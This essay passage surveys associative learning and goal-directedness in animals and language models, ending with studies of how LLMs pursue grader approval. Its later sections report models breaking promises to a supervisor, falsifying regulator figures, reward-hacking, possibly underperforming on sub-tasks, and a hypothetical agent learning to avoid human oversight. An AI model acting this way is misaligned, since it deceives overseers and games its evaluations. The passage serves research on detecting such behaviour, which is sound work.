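3. Second-order conditioning. The animal learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then plays a tone before the light, without giving any food. If the animal starts to respond to the tone, it has built a new link on top of an old one.
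4. Trace conditioning. The tone stops before the food or shock arrives, so the animal has to connect the outcome with something that is no longer there.
5. Values that can change quickly. The experimenter swaps which of two stimuli brings the reward, and counts how many trials the animal needs to switch. This is reversal learning. A related test makes the reward itself worthless.

The list has grown since 2016, when the definition required only compound stimuli, novel stimuli and second-order conditioning. Bronfman and colleagues had already linked trace conditioning to the mechanisms behind these three features at that time. An animal with only those three features on the current list would have qualified in 2016 but not in 2020.

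### Which animals probably have it

Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture from fragmentary evidence that UAL is present in most vertebrates, some arthropods and the coleoid cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). If they are right, UAL evolved at least three times.

| Animals | What experiments found | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Rats, rabbits, pigeons, goldfish | Learning about novel compounds, second-order conditioning and trace conditioning | Researchers tested each ability separately |
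| Honeybees, fruit flies | Learning about novel visual compounds; second-order and simple trace conditioning with smells | Vision and smell may use different mechanisms, and a smell may linger through the gap |
| Octopuses | Avoidance of a red ball after shocks, while still approaching a white one | A simple circuit may be enough |
| Pond snails | Second-order conditioning with simple tastes | Birch and colleagues knew of no matching tests with compound stimuli |
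| *Aplysia*, segmented worms, nematodes | Associative learning that looks limited | Researchers have studied few species |

As of 2020, Birch and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested the features in combination, for instance by testing a rat for second-order trace conditioning with compound stimuli. They think rats very plausibly have the features in combination because rats have shown them on separate occasions. That inference seems reasonable for rats but weaker for bees, because bees' visual learning and their learning about smells might each fall short of UAL alone.

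Later work has removed one of these doubts. Grover and colleagues reported in 2022 that fruit flies can learn about a visual stimulus across a gap of up to 20 seconds. An image does not linger as a smell does, so the flies must have kept some record of it. But learning across a gap, known as trace conditioning, is still only one element. In 2024 the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb used it as a stand-in for all the others, relying on Birch and colleagues' prediction that the elements form a cluster.

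The octopus result is also weaker than it looks. Bronfman and colleagues count the learning as compound because the octopuses avoided red balls but still approached white balls of the same shape. An octopus that ignored shape and learned only to avoid red would do the same. *Designing Brains for Pain*, a critique of claims about pain in molluscs, adds that the researchers who described the underlying circuit found it fitted a simple feed-forward model, in which signals travel in one direction. Bronfman and colleagues hold that UAL needs signals to travel in both directions, with higher levels predicting sensory input and correcting their predictions when they are wrong.

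### Learning without a brain

Jellyfish and sea anemones have nerve nets and no conventional brain, and most researchers long thought that they could not form associations. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, a review of 600 million years of cognitive evolution, found a few negative results and one positive report, in a sea anemone, that later work had failed to replicate. Two experiments published in 2023 provided new evidence that these animals can form associations.

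Botton-Amiot and colleagues trained starlet sea anemones with a light and an electric shock. They randomly assigned groups of 10 or 18 animals, according to ScienceAlert's *These sea creatures don't need a brain to learn*. Some animals received the light and the shock together, and others received them at unrelated times. When the light later came on alone, 72% of the paired animals pulled in their tentacles, according to *Starlet sea anemones found to be capable of associative learning* (2023). The unpaired animals are a necessary comparison because an anemone that has had several shocks might flinch at anything.

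The other experiment used the Caribbean box jellyfish, which is the size of a fingernail and hunts among mangrove roots that it must avoid bumping into. It has about a thousand nerve cells, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023). A team led by Jan Bielecki and Anders Garm found that the jellyfish learned from collisions to avoid obstacles. The team then removed the rhopalia, the small structures that carry the animal's eyes, and trained these isolated rhopalia by pairing the sight of an obstacle with the signal of a collision. Five training sessions were enough for the rhopalia to learn, according to Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain*. The rhopalia did not learn when the researchers uncoupled the two signals.

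Bielecki and colleagues classify this as operant conditioning, which Godfrey-Smith's survey had found in bees, crabs and crickets but not in any worms. In the survey, classical conditioning was widespread and operant conditioning was confined to a few groups. If Bielecki and colleagues are right, that pattern partly reflects which experiments people had tried. The jellyfish team succeeded with a task that the animal faces in its own habitat.

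These results fit the description of limited learning and do not show that jellyfish have UAL, because the jellyfish adjusted a defensive response it already had to a kind of object it already avoided. They do move the lower threshold, between animals that learn by association and animals that don't. In a passage quoted in Freethink's *Jellyfish surprise scientists by learning without a brain*, Bielecki and colleagues suggest that operant conditioning may be "a fundamental property of all nervous systems". *What associative learning in insects tells us about the evolution of learning* similarly presents the view that any nervous system should be able to learn because the ability comes with having one. If that is correct, associative learning by itself marks no transition after the first neurons evolved. The list of animals without UAL could change just as abruptly as the old list of animals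 without associative learning, since it rests on even fewer experiments.

Some researchers extend associative learning beyond animals. Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, accept a 2016 report that plants can learn associations and suggest that single-celled organisms may be able to as well. Both claims are in dispute. McGregor, Vasas and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Associative Learning in Chemical Networks*, evolved simulated networks of chemicals that could learn correlations between signals, and the simplest needed only one core reaction. This shows that a single cell could learn in principle, but not that any real cell does.

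### Learning without awareness

If the case for UAL as a marker of consciousness is right, trace conditioning should be impossible with a stimulus that a person never consciously notices. The classic evidence comes from a 1998 experiment in which Clark and Squire played people a tone, waited, and then blew a puff of air at one eye. Only the people who noticed that the tone came before the puff learned to blink at the tone. Distracting them with a film interfered with the learning. In a later study, Manns, Clark and Squire asked some participants to predict the air puff and others to predict their own blinks, and only those predicting the puff learned.

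Other results suggest that trace conditioning can occur without awareness. Arzi and colleagues reported it in sleeping people in 2012. *Fishnition*, a paper about cognition and consciousness in fish, cites evidence that it also occurs in patients in a vegetative state and with masked stimuli, which experimenters hide from awareness. Sleepers and patients may have some experience that they cannot report, so those two findings are open to argument. The finding with masked stimuli is harder to dismiss. Bronfman and colleagues can partly explain it, because they expect awareness to matter mainly for new stimuli. In an earlier experiment, masked pictures of angry faces produced conditioning, while masked pictures of flowers and mushrooms did not. But the 2020 prediction covers trace conditioning in general, so it still looks too strong.

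Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, makes an objection that would survive even if the experiments had all come out in the marker's favour. Supporters like UAL because it seems not to depend on any one theory of consciousness. Gottlieb argues that it does:

1. Trace conditioning requires attention to the stimulus, and requires holding it in working memory.
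2. A stimulus in working memory is globally accessible, meaning that many parts of the mind can use it.
3. So trace conditioning is evidence of consciousness only if global access is.
4. For global access to be evidence of consciousness, it has to make consciousness probable, and there also has to be an explanatory connection between the two.

The last condition addresses cases like a man taking his wife's birth control pills. He almost certainly won't become pregnant, but taking the pills is no evidence of that, because they aren't the reason he won't.

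Gottlieb then asks which theories supply the connection. Global workspace theory does, since it holds that a perception is conscious because it has become globally accessible, and so does a close relative of that theory. Recurrent processing theory does not, because it explains conscious vision by signals looping back within the visual system, whether or not the rest of the mind can use the result. Most higher-order theories don't either, because they require a creature to be aware of its own mental states, and bridging a 20-second gap is no evidence that a fruit fly has such awareness. So the fly's success supports fly consciousness on only a few theories.

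This is a serious problem for anyone using UAL to decide which animals are conscious. *Animal sentience*, an overview of the field, already treats trace conditioning on its own as weak evidence. The problem matters less for agency, because the ability to remember a past event and use it in choosing what to do affects a system's behaviour whichever theory of consciousness is true.

### Evolving learners from nothing

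Fossils do not preserve learning, so researchers cannot observe its origin in animals. Pontes and colleagues instead observed learning evolve in Avida, a software platform in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each population held at most 3,600 programs and began with an ancestor that could only reproduce, not move or sense anything.

Every program spent its life on a trail of nutrients laid out on a grid. The squares carried numbers. The number for "go straight on" was always 0 and the number for an empty square was always −1, so evolution could build responses to them into the program. The numbers for "turn left" and "turn right" were random and changed for each new life, which meant that a program could get them right consistently only by learning. The experimenters scored each program as

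task quality = (new nutrient squares visited − empty squares visited) ÷ nutrient squares in the trail,

counting negative scores as zero. A higher score made a program's offspring run, and therefore reproduce, faster. The programs could not sense their own scores.

There were four environments, with 50 populations in each. They differed only in how predictable the beginning of the trail was.

| Start of the trail | Populations that finished it | By learning | By error recovery | By a hybrid |
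|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn always right | 18 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| First turn left, second right | 13 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Turns predictable by counting squares | 23 | 3 | 20 | 0 |
| Turns random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Error recovery was the most common solution. A program using it turned the same way at every bend and, if it landed on an empty square, stepped back and tried the other way. It repeated this mistake throughout its life but still scored around 80%. The learners made the mistake once, remembered the number they had misinterpreted, and scored 97% to 99%. But error recovery worked well enough, and its short programs ran quickly, so learning often offered little advantage.

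When the turns were random, no population got past the first bend. That environment offered real choices and cues that stayed reliable for a lifetime, which were all that learning required according to earlier theory, but it lacked an easy beginning where simple reflexes could evolve first. In all 21 learning lineages that Pontes and colleagues traced from the two experiments, movement evolved first, then sensing, then navigation by reflex, and finally learning.

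All the learners in this experiment could learn only once. If the numbers for left and right were swapped halfway along a trail, the learners took every subsequent turn wrong and fell back on error recovery. So Pontes and colleagues evolved another 900 populations on trails with a swap near the end. Eighteen evolved some ability to reverse what they had learned, and ten of those could do it any number of times. Pontes (2021), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Cognition*, then added a cue that changed the meaning of the next one, so that programs had to learn combinations of cues. Two of 2,400 populations managed this, and at least one of them could learn its cues only once.

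In these programs, the elements of UAL appeared separately, each only when the environment required it. In some lineages where the cues never changed, ancestors that could relearn had descendants that performed better but could not relearn. A bee's environment requires all of the elements at once, which may be why they seem to occur together in bees. An AI's training environment might require only some of them.

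The transitions were also abrupt. In one lineage, a single mutation raised the score from 81% to 98% in one generation. The parts, including code for storing a cue in memory, had existed for many generations, but the ancestors gained nothing from that code until the mutation connected it to their error recovery. Behavioural tests alone would have given no warning of the jump. Reading the code might have revealed the unused memory, but predicting the jump would still have required guessing how that memory would come to be used. Ferguson and Ofria (2023) have since used the same platform to study how earlier mutations prepare the way for learning.

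### What a learning machine would need

Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021), in *When Will Robots Be Sentient?*, asked what it would take to build UAL into a machine. They thought the machine would have to be highly sensitive to its environment and have an ultimate value, such as its own persistence, that gives all its behaviour and learning a shared context. They suggested it might have to be made of soft materials that respond to many conditions, and that its body and behaviour might have to develop together in stages, as an animal's do. A machine like this would learn across domains and be a step towards a sentient one.

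Today's language models developed differently. Reinforcement learning takes its core idea from Skinner's psychology, and University of Iowa's *The close link between artificial intelligence and associative learning in pigeons* (2025) describes it as a supercharged version of the associative processes in a pigeon's brain. But a pigeon keeps learning this way until it dies, whereas most networks stay fixed once they are in use. A released model picks up new things mainly through its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. It can use an invented word correctly after seeing it defined, or follow a rule the user has just made up. Nothing carries over to a later session unless the surrounding software saves notes and shows them to the model next time, or the model is trained further.

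| Feature of UAL | Within one session | Across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Compound stimuli | A model can apply a rule about a combination | Only if notes record the combination |
| Novel stimuli | Invented symbols will do | The symbol is new again unless notes mention it |
| Second-order conditioning | A model can chain one stated link to another | The chain has to be in the notes |
| Trace conditioning | There is no real gap, because the earlier text is still in view | There is a real gap |
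| Quick changes of value | A model can act on a correction at once | An old note may compete with a new one |

The row on trace conditioning has the same flaw as the experiments with bees and smells. A rat has to remember the tone after it stops, but the description of the tone stays in a model's context, so a model's success is much weaker evidence of memory.

The 2021 requirements include a soft body, animal-like development and self-persistence as an ultimate value. Language models have neither of the first two, and nobody deliberately gives them the third. Yet they handle new problems in law, medicine and programming within a single session, which may mean that general learning never needed those things. Bronfman and colleagues could reply that the models did nearly all their learning in training, from an enormous record of what humans had already learned, and that a session adds little.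 The word "unlimited" supports this reply, because Birch and colleagues require links that can accumulate over a lifetime without a fixed end, and a model that starts afresh each session doesn't accumulate any. A system that kept and revised its own notes for years would be harder to classify.

### A protocol for language models

The experiments with stipulated pain and hidden valence tested what moves a model to choose, which is a different question from how freely it can form new associations. A direct test of UAL could use a simple game in which meaningless symbols appear, the model chooses between two actions, and points follow. The instructions would give no rules. It could run as follows:

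1. Show each symbol before training and discard any that the model already treats as good or bad.
2. Take away points after symbol A and after symbol B, and award points after the two together. Then repeat with fresh symbols, to see whether the model can do it for any pair.
3. Show a new pair, C and D, just before A and B, without awarding any points. Check whether the model now chooses C and D.
4. Repeat this with a gap, and delete C and D from the context before A and B appear. The model may keep whatever internal state or notes it normally would.
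5. Swap the gains and losses, and count the trials until the model's choices follow.

Deleting C and D in the fourth step makes it a test of second-order trace conditioning with compound stimuli, which Birch and colleagues had never seen tested in animals. With 20 choices in a stage, a model that guesses at random would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time.

The comparison groups matter as much as the stages. One group should see the same symbols and points in an unrelated order, like the anemones that got light and shock at different times. A base model and an agent that never learned from text would help to distinguish learning from mimicry. The experimenters should record beforehand how much memory each system has. Otherwise they might not realize that a system failed the fourth step only because its notes were turned off.

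Passing would not show whether the five abilities depend on a shared mechanism. In humans, rabbits and rats, damage to the hippocampus disrupts trace conditioning, and Birch and colleagues would expect it to disrupt second-order conditioning and learning about compounds too. Researchers could easily run a similar test on a model by disabling the components it uses to bridge the gap between stimulus and outcome, then repeating the other stages. If reversal and compound learning were unaffected, the model would have five separate abilities that happen to match the list.

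### What a pass would say about danger

Honeybees and fruit flies probably have UAL but pose little threat to people. The Morris worm caused widespread disruption without learning anything. UAL lets a system acquire new goals and new means, but it does not determine which goals the system acquires or give it the power to do serious harm. UAL would be close to useless as a general alarm, because a capable model would probably pass most of the protocol within a single session, and so would thousands of harmless copies of it.

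The version that runs across sessions could be more informative, because tests done before release only describe the model as it was then. If the system can keep attaching value to new things and retain those values between sessions, its later behaviour may depend on associations that no tester saw. For instance, it could learn that a certain kind of log entry comes before a human interrupts its work, and then that some other event comes before the log entry. Neither link is harmful by itself, but together they could teach the system to avoid oversight without anyone intending that.

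Such a system could also learn something wrong and retain it. Birch and colleagues expect animals with UAL to over-learn, because part of a pattern can trigger a response that is appropriate only to the whole pattern. They predict that these animals evolved ways to limit the damage, including active forgetting. An AI agent with permanent notes has no such protection unless someone builds it in.

The result to look for is learning that lasts, changes what the system treats as worth pursuing, and happens without a developer's involvement. This is narrower than unlimited associative learning, and a developer can check for it by repeating the original tests on a copy that has been in use for some months. But a change in which symbols or events a system approaches does not show that it is pursuing an outcome, because a long chain of associations can produce very flexible behaviour in an animal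 that does not know what its actions are for.

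## Goal-directed action and tests that change what a goal is worth

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food pellets. If it presses because it wants a pellet and expects pressing to produce one, the press is a goal-directed action. If the sight of the lever sets off pressing because food has often followed, the press is a habit. Thorndike's law of effect is enough to explain a habit. On that account, food strengthens the link between the lever and the press, but the rat need not remember anything about the food.

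A rat with the goal and a rat with the habit behave alike for as long as the lever works and the pellets taste good. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for a goal-directed action, which he and Cecilia Heyes described in 1990 in terms of belief and desire:

- Belief: the action depends on what it causes. If pressing no longer makes any difference to the food, the animal stops pressing.
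- Desire: the action depends on what the outcome is worth now. If the food becomes worthless, the animal stops pressing, even before it has had a chance to press and be disappointed.

Wanting an outcome is not enough to make an action goal-directed. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger gave chicks a food cup that moved away at twice their speed when they approached it and caught up with them when they walked away. The chicks clearly wanted the food, but they kept chasing it even though this moved it farther away.

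### Making the food worthless

Outcome devaluation tests the desire criterion. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used two kinds of food pellet. Hungry rats earned one kind by pressing a lever and received the other from time to time regardless of what they did. The experimenters then took the lever away, let the rats eat one of the foods, and injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. They repeated this until the rats refused that food. For some rats it was the food they had earned, and for others the free food. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever but delivered no pellets.

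The rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than those that had come to dislike the free food. Both groups had suffered the same illness, so feeling unwell in the box can't explain the difference. The law of effect can't explain it either, because the lever was absent during the illness and pressing it produced nothing during the test. The rats must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad.

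They did not stop pressing completely, which suggests that some habit was also present. Holman had reported in 1975 that rats kept pressing for a saccharin solution that they would no longer drink. In 1982, Adams reported that sensitivity to devaluation depended heavily on the amount of training. Rats were sensitive after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500, when they pressed for food that they then refused to eat. Rats also form habits more readily when food becomes available only after an interval, so that extra presses earn almost nothing, than when food depends on the number of presses.

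A rat that has a goal can also fail the test because it has not yet learned that the goal has lost its value. Balleine and Dickinson found in 1991 that rats that had been sick once after eating a food kept pressing a lever for it until they had tasted it again. Anyone who runs a devaluation test on an animal or a machine therefore has to check separately that the value has changed for the subject.

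### Cutting the link between action and outcome

Contingency degradation tests the belief criterion. The food stays as good as ever, but the experimenter starts giving it away. A simple measure of how much an action matters is

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press).

Suppose the rat gets food in 5% of the seconds in which it presses and none otherwise, so ΔP is 5%. If the experimenter also delivers food in 5% of the seconds in which the rat does *not* press, ΔP falls to zero. Each press is still just as likely to be followed by food, so a mechanism that only strengthened rewarded presses would not make the rat press less. Yet rats do press less, as Hammond showed in 1980 with thirsty rats working for water.

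Brembs's doubt about operant learning, that the rat may have learned only that the feeling of pressing predicts food, applies here too. A rat might also press because the lever itself has become attractive through its association with food, and lose interest in the lever when the food loses its value. Dickinson and colleagues addressed this second explanation in 1996 by replacing the lever with a pole that rats could push left for one food and right for another. After the experimenters devalued one food, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. Both responses used the same pole in the same place, so the pole's attractiveness could not explain which way the rats pushed.

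### Which animals pass

Rats have passed both tests many times. There is less evidence for most other animals, and it often comes from tasks that leave out one of the criteria.

| Animals | What experimenters found | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Rats | Sensitivity to devaluation and to contingency after moderate training | How reliably longer training removes it |
| Macaques | After eating their fill of one food, they choose objects that hide another | They choose among objects, not actions |
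| Humans | Adults pass; in a 2008 study children under about two did not | Whether overtraining produces habits in the laboratory |
| Scrub-jays | They search less for hidden food of a kind they have just eaten their fill of | Searching for food is not an arbitrary learned action |
| Crickets | After short training, they respond less to a smell that predicts water once they have drunk; after long training they don't | The response is classically conditioned, so nothing tests whether they know what an action causes |

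The overtraining effect is the most disputed part of this literature. In 2018 de Wit and colleagues published five failed attempts to produce habits in people by extended practice. Even in rats, the effect depends on the set-up. Kosaki and Dickinson reported in 2010 that rats with one action and one food became habitual after long training, while rats with two actions that earned different foods remained goal-directed. "Goal-directed" therefore describes a particular behaviour in a particular setting, and the same rat can be goal-directed at one lever and habitual at another.

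Few researchers have run both tests on fish, reptiles or invertebrates. Tomasello places goal-directed agency at the origin of vertebrates, but devaluation experiments can't yet confirm or refute that date.

### Stored values and computed values

Reinforcement learning has its own version of this distinction. A model-free learner stores one number for each action, its estimate of how good the action is, and adjusts the number after each try:

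Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where Q is the stored value, r is the reward that has just arrived and α is the learning rate. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and calculates the value of the action when it needs it:

Q = P(food | press) × V(food).

Suppose every press has brought a pellet worth 1, so both learners value pressing at 1. Then the food goes bad, and V(food) drops to 0. The model-based learner's value for pressing drops to 0 at once, but the model-free learner's stays at 1 because nothing has changed its stored value. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten unrewarded presses would lower it to about 0.35. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that animals have both systems and rely on whichever is less uncertain at the time. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region, stay sensitive to devaluation after training that makes intact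 rats habitual, which fits the idea that two systems work side by side.

The match is not perfect. An intermediate kind of learner, the successor representation, stores how often each action leads to each later state and keeps the value of those states separately. It passes a devaluation test because it can look up the new value immediately. But if an experimenter changes which action leads where, its stored frequencies are out of date and it keeps acting as before. It meets the desire criterion but can fail the belief criterion, which is a good reason to run both tests.

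We also can't tell whether a system is goal-directed from how it was trained. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) used model-free methods to train networks to forage in ForageWorld, a simulated environment where an agent must explore, remember patches of food and survive. The networks developed a memory for patches and what the researchers call implicit future planning. So model-free training can produce a network that doesn't act out of habit.

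### Goal-directedness as a number

Devaluation gives a verdict about one action. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and colleagues proposed a number that applies to any system that makes choices. As Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, present the definition, a decision is goal-directed toward a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) to the extent that we can predict it well by supposing that it optimises that function. For a single choice, the measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

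MEG(U) = max over β of E[ log₂ π_β(a | s) − log₂(1/n) ], with π_β(a | s) = exp(β·U(s, a)) ÷ Σ_b exp(β·U(s, b)).

Here s is the situation, a is the action the system took, n is the number of actions open to it, and U(s, a) is the action's expected utility. The imaginary agent π_β picks at random when β = 0, and as β grows it picks the action with the highest U almost every time. E is an average over what the real system did. The measure is called "maximum entropy" because π_β is the most random of all the agents that would do equally well by U, so using it requires as few assumptions as possible about the system apart from how well it does. Subtracting log₂(1/n) compares π_β's prediction with a random guess.

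MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the idea with a mouse looking for cheese, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can smell which side the cheese is on and goes to the correct side 80% of the time. The utility is 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

1. The imaginary agent goes the right way with probability e^β ÷ (e^β + 1).
2. The prediction is best when that probability is 0.8, which happens at β = ln 4, or about 1.39.
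3. On each correct turn, the prediction beats a coin flip by log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5) = 0.68 bits. On each wrong turn it does worse by 1.32 bits.
4. The average is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32, or about 0.28 bits.

A mouse that always went the right way would score 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that wandered at random would score 0.

If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse with a fixed habit of turning left scores the full 1 bit, the same as a mouse that is seeking the cheese. If the cheese then moves around, the habitual mouse's score drops to 0. The score's reliability therefore depends on the range of situations tested, and a system observed only in conditions like its training can get a perfect score from habit alone. The formula provides a way to score the results of a devaluation experiment, but does not replace the experiment.

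Someone also has to supply the utility function, or at least a family of candidates to search. This is a problem for a developer worried about unintended goals, because a goal outside the family goes undetected. Another difficulty is that the mouse that was right 80% of the time may have wanted the cheese badly and made its mistakes because it had a poor sense of smell.

### Separating skill from effort

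Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how much of its ability a model uses when it has a goal, separately from how much ability it has. Their tasks are set in a simulated world of toy blocks. In one, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from blocks whose heights it can measure only roughly. They use separate sub-tasks to estimate how well the model measures, chooses and stacks blocks. From these estimates they predict how well it would do if it used those abilities fully, then score its actual result on a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for the predicted result. In an invented example, if random behaviour gives a tower of 4 units, full use of the model's abilities would give 10, and the model builds 7, its score is (7 − 4) ÷ (10 − 4), or 0.5.

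They tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that most did not fully use their abilities. Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, differed from plain task performance, and improved only moderately when the prompt urged the model to try hard. These models are now old, so their scores are of little use for judging current systems, but separating effort from skill is still useful. But a model that held back on the sub-tasks would lower the estimate of its ability and so appear more goal-directed than it was.

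Developers also usually want a high score, because Everitt and colleagues measured how well an agent pursues the goal in its prompt. To serve as a warning, a test needs to show which goal the system pursues when its assigned goal and another goal call for different actions.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) examined goal pursuit in both a model's behaviour and its internal representations. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had to move through text mazes to a goal square, one step at a time, with the whole maze in view. The mazes came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, with ten mazes for each combination and ten attempts at each maze. The share of optimal steps fell as the mazes got larger and denser.

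They then reflected, rotated or transposed the mazes, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes leave the difficulty the same, and none of them significantly affected performance, so the model was evidently not relying on a preference for, say, moving right. When a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, it succeeded every time.

The most informative change was to remove the door but leave the key, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal steps went toward the key. In another maze, with two equally short routes, the model collected a useless key in 67.3% of attempts. It reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts with the key present and 75.5% without it, but with about a hundred pairs of attempts, that difference is too small to support a firm conclusion.

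This is a rough contingency test. Fetching a key normally opens a way through, but here it does nothing, and the model is partly insensitive to the change. It more likely learned to value keys from the many texts and games in which they are useful than from overtraining like the rat's, since it had not spent weeks fetching keys in these mazes. The same agent passed four alterations and partly failed another, so a single test would have made it look either more or less goal-directed than it is.

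Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and some of the agent's upcoming steps. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some moves that look like mistakes in the real maze may make sense on the map. The activity encoded more of the overall layout and longer plans before the model reasoned in text about its next move, and mostly the next step afterwards. As with the Gemma experiment, decoding the map doesn't show that the model uses it, though the agreement between map and moves is some evidence that it does.

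### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of this kind is objective. In their view, a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system, and that fit depends on choices the researcher made in building the model. They support this with variations on the mouse example.

Three variations on the example of a mouse seeking cheese can be used to test a definition of goal-directedness. In the first, there is no cheese, so every path is equally good and wandering at random is optimal. In the second, a stone replaces the mouse, and since it can't move, staying still is the best it can do. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns. The worry is that under a careless definition, the stone would count as wanting cheese.

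The formula handles these cases better than that suggests. If every available action has the same utility, the imaginary agent is a random agent at every value of β, and the score is 0 whatever the system does. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that MacDermott and colleagues prove a result of this kind for systems that can't affect the utility in question, but they reply that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but this limitation is familiar. An experimenter can't find out whether a rat wants food if the food arrives whatever the rat does. It is sensible to read a 0 in such a case as a sign that the situation didn't test for the goal.

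Their problem of granularity is harder. A mouse running through a maze may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may or may not still go for the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. Each of these goals predicts the same run. Devaluation experiments can separate some of them. If a rat has eaten its fill of one food and stops working for that food but still works for another, it wasn't simply working to relieve hunger. But each experiment separates only the goals that someone thought to compare, and finer distinctions always remain.

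They also consider two mice competing for the cheese. If each has to guess what the other will do, the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and the single-agent formula no longer applies. This is a practical objection to using such measures on AI agents that routinely deal with people and with one another. Looking inside the network still requires someone to decide what counts as having a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers on internal activity to separate networks trained with sparse rewards from networks trained with dense ones, and took sparse rewards as the sign of goal-directedness.

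So the argument refutes the idea that a system has one true goal that a good enough instrument could detect, but it is much weaker against a comparison between two named goals. In a given setting, the question of whether an agent will favor its user or the process that scores it has an answer, even if "its user" could be defined more precisely. This kind of comparison is usually enough for a warning.

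### Changing what the grader wants

A useful devaluation test for a language model has to change the agent's reasons without issuing an instruction, and then record what the agent does before any new reward arrives. The simplest test is to tell an agent halfway through a report that nobody needs the report any more. The agent will probably stop, but this shows little more than that it reads its instructions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues have come closest to a useful test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) and, at greater length, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

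They looked for the goal of winning approval from the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one produce the same outputs, just as the two rats behave the same while the lever works.

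When a prompt states the grader's preferences, models sometimes recognise the statement as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) on invented documents such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, about 4,600 for each claim. The documents described what the grader or someone else preferred but never showed an AI system acting on it, so the model had no example to copy.

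Their preliminary version, with one claim at a time, did not work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style of code, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. They therefore set two parties against each other and trained a second copy of the model on the reverse:

grader gap = rate of behaviour f when the grader wants f and the rival wants the opposite − rate of f when the preferences are swapped.

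If the documents merely brought f to mind, both copies would show more of it and the gap would stay near zero.

They applied this to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The behaviours were trivial programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and the grader's preferences were set against those of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. This required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints favoured the grader's preferred style more than earlier ones did, whichever party it was set against. When two of the other parties disagreed, the models' preference between them changed much less across checkpoints. The shift towards the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and small or uncertain on the other two.

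The next experiment tested honesty. To finish a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool and then use it anyway. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that demands honesty, while the other described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that demands finishing the task. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

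| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A tester who saw only the 9% would have thought the late checkpoint was more honest than the early one. A second task, in which the model could falsify figures in a report to a regulator, showed the same pattern. The gaps are more reliable than the individual rates, because both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early checkpoint, perhaps just because they contained so much about honesty.

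To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the user, the grader or the leadership. In nearly every comparison, the test correctly identified the party that the version was trained to please. The exception was the version meant to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training, and note that the original model already leaned toward the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to reward-hack. This training raised the average grader gap on one style from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, which had learned the hacking less thoroughly.

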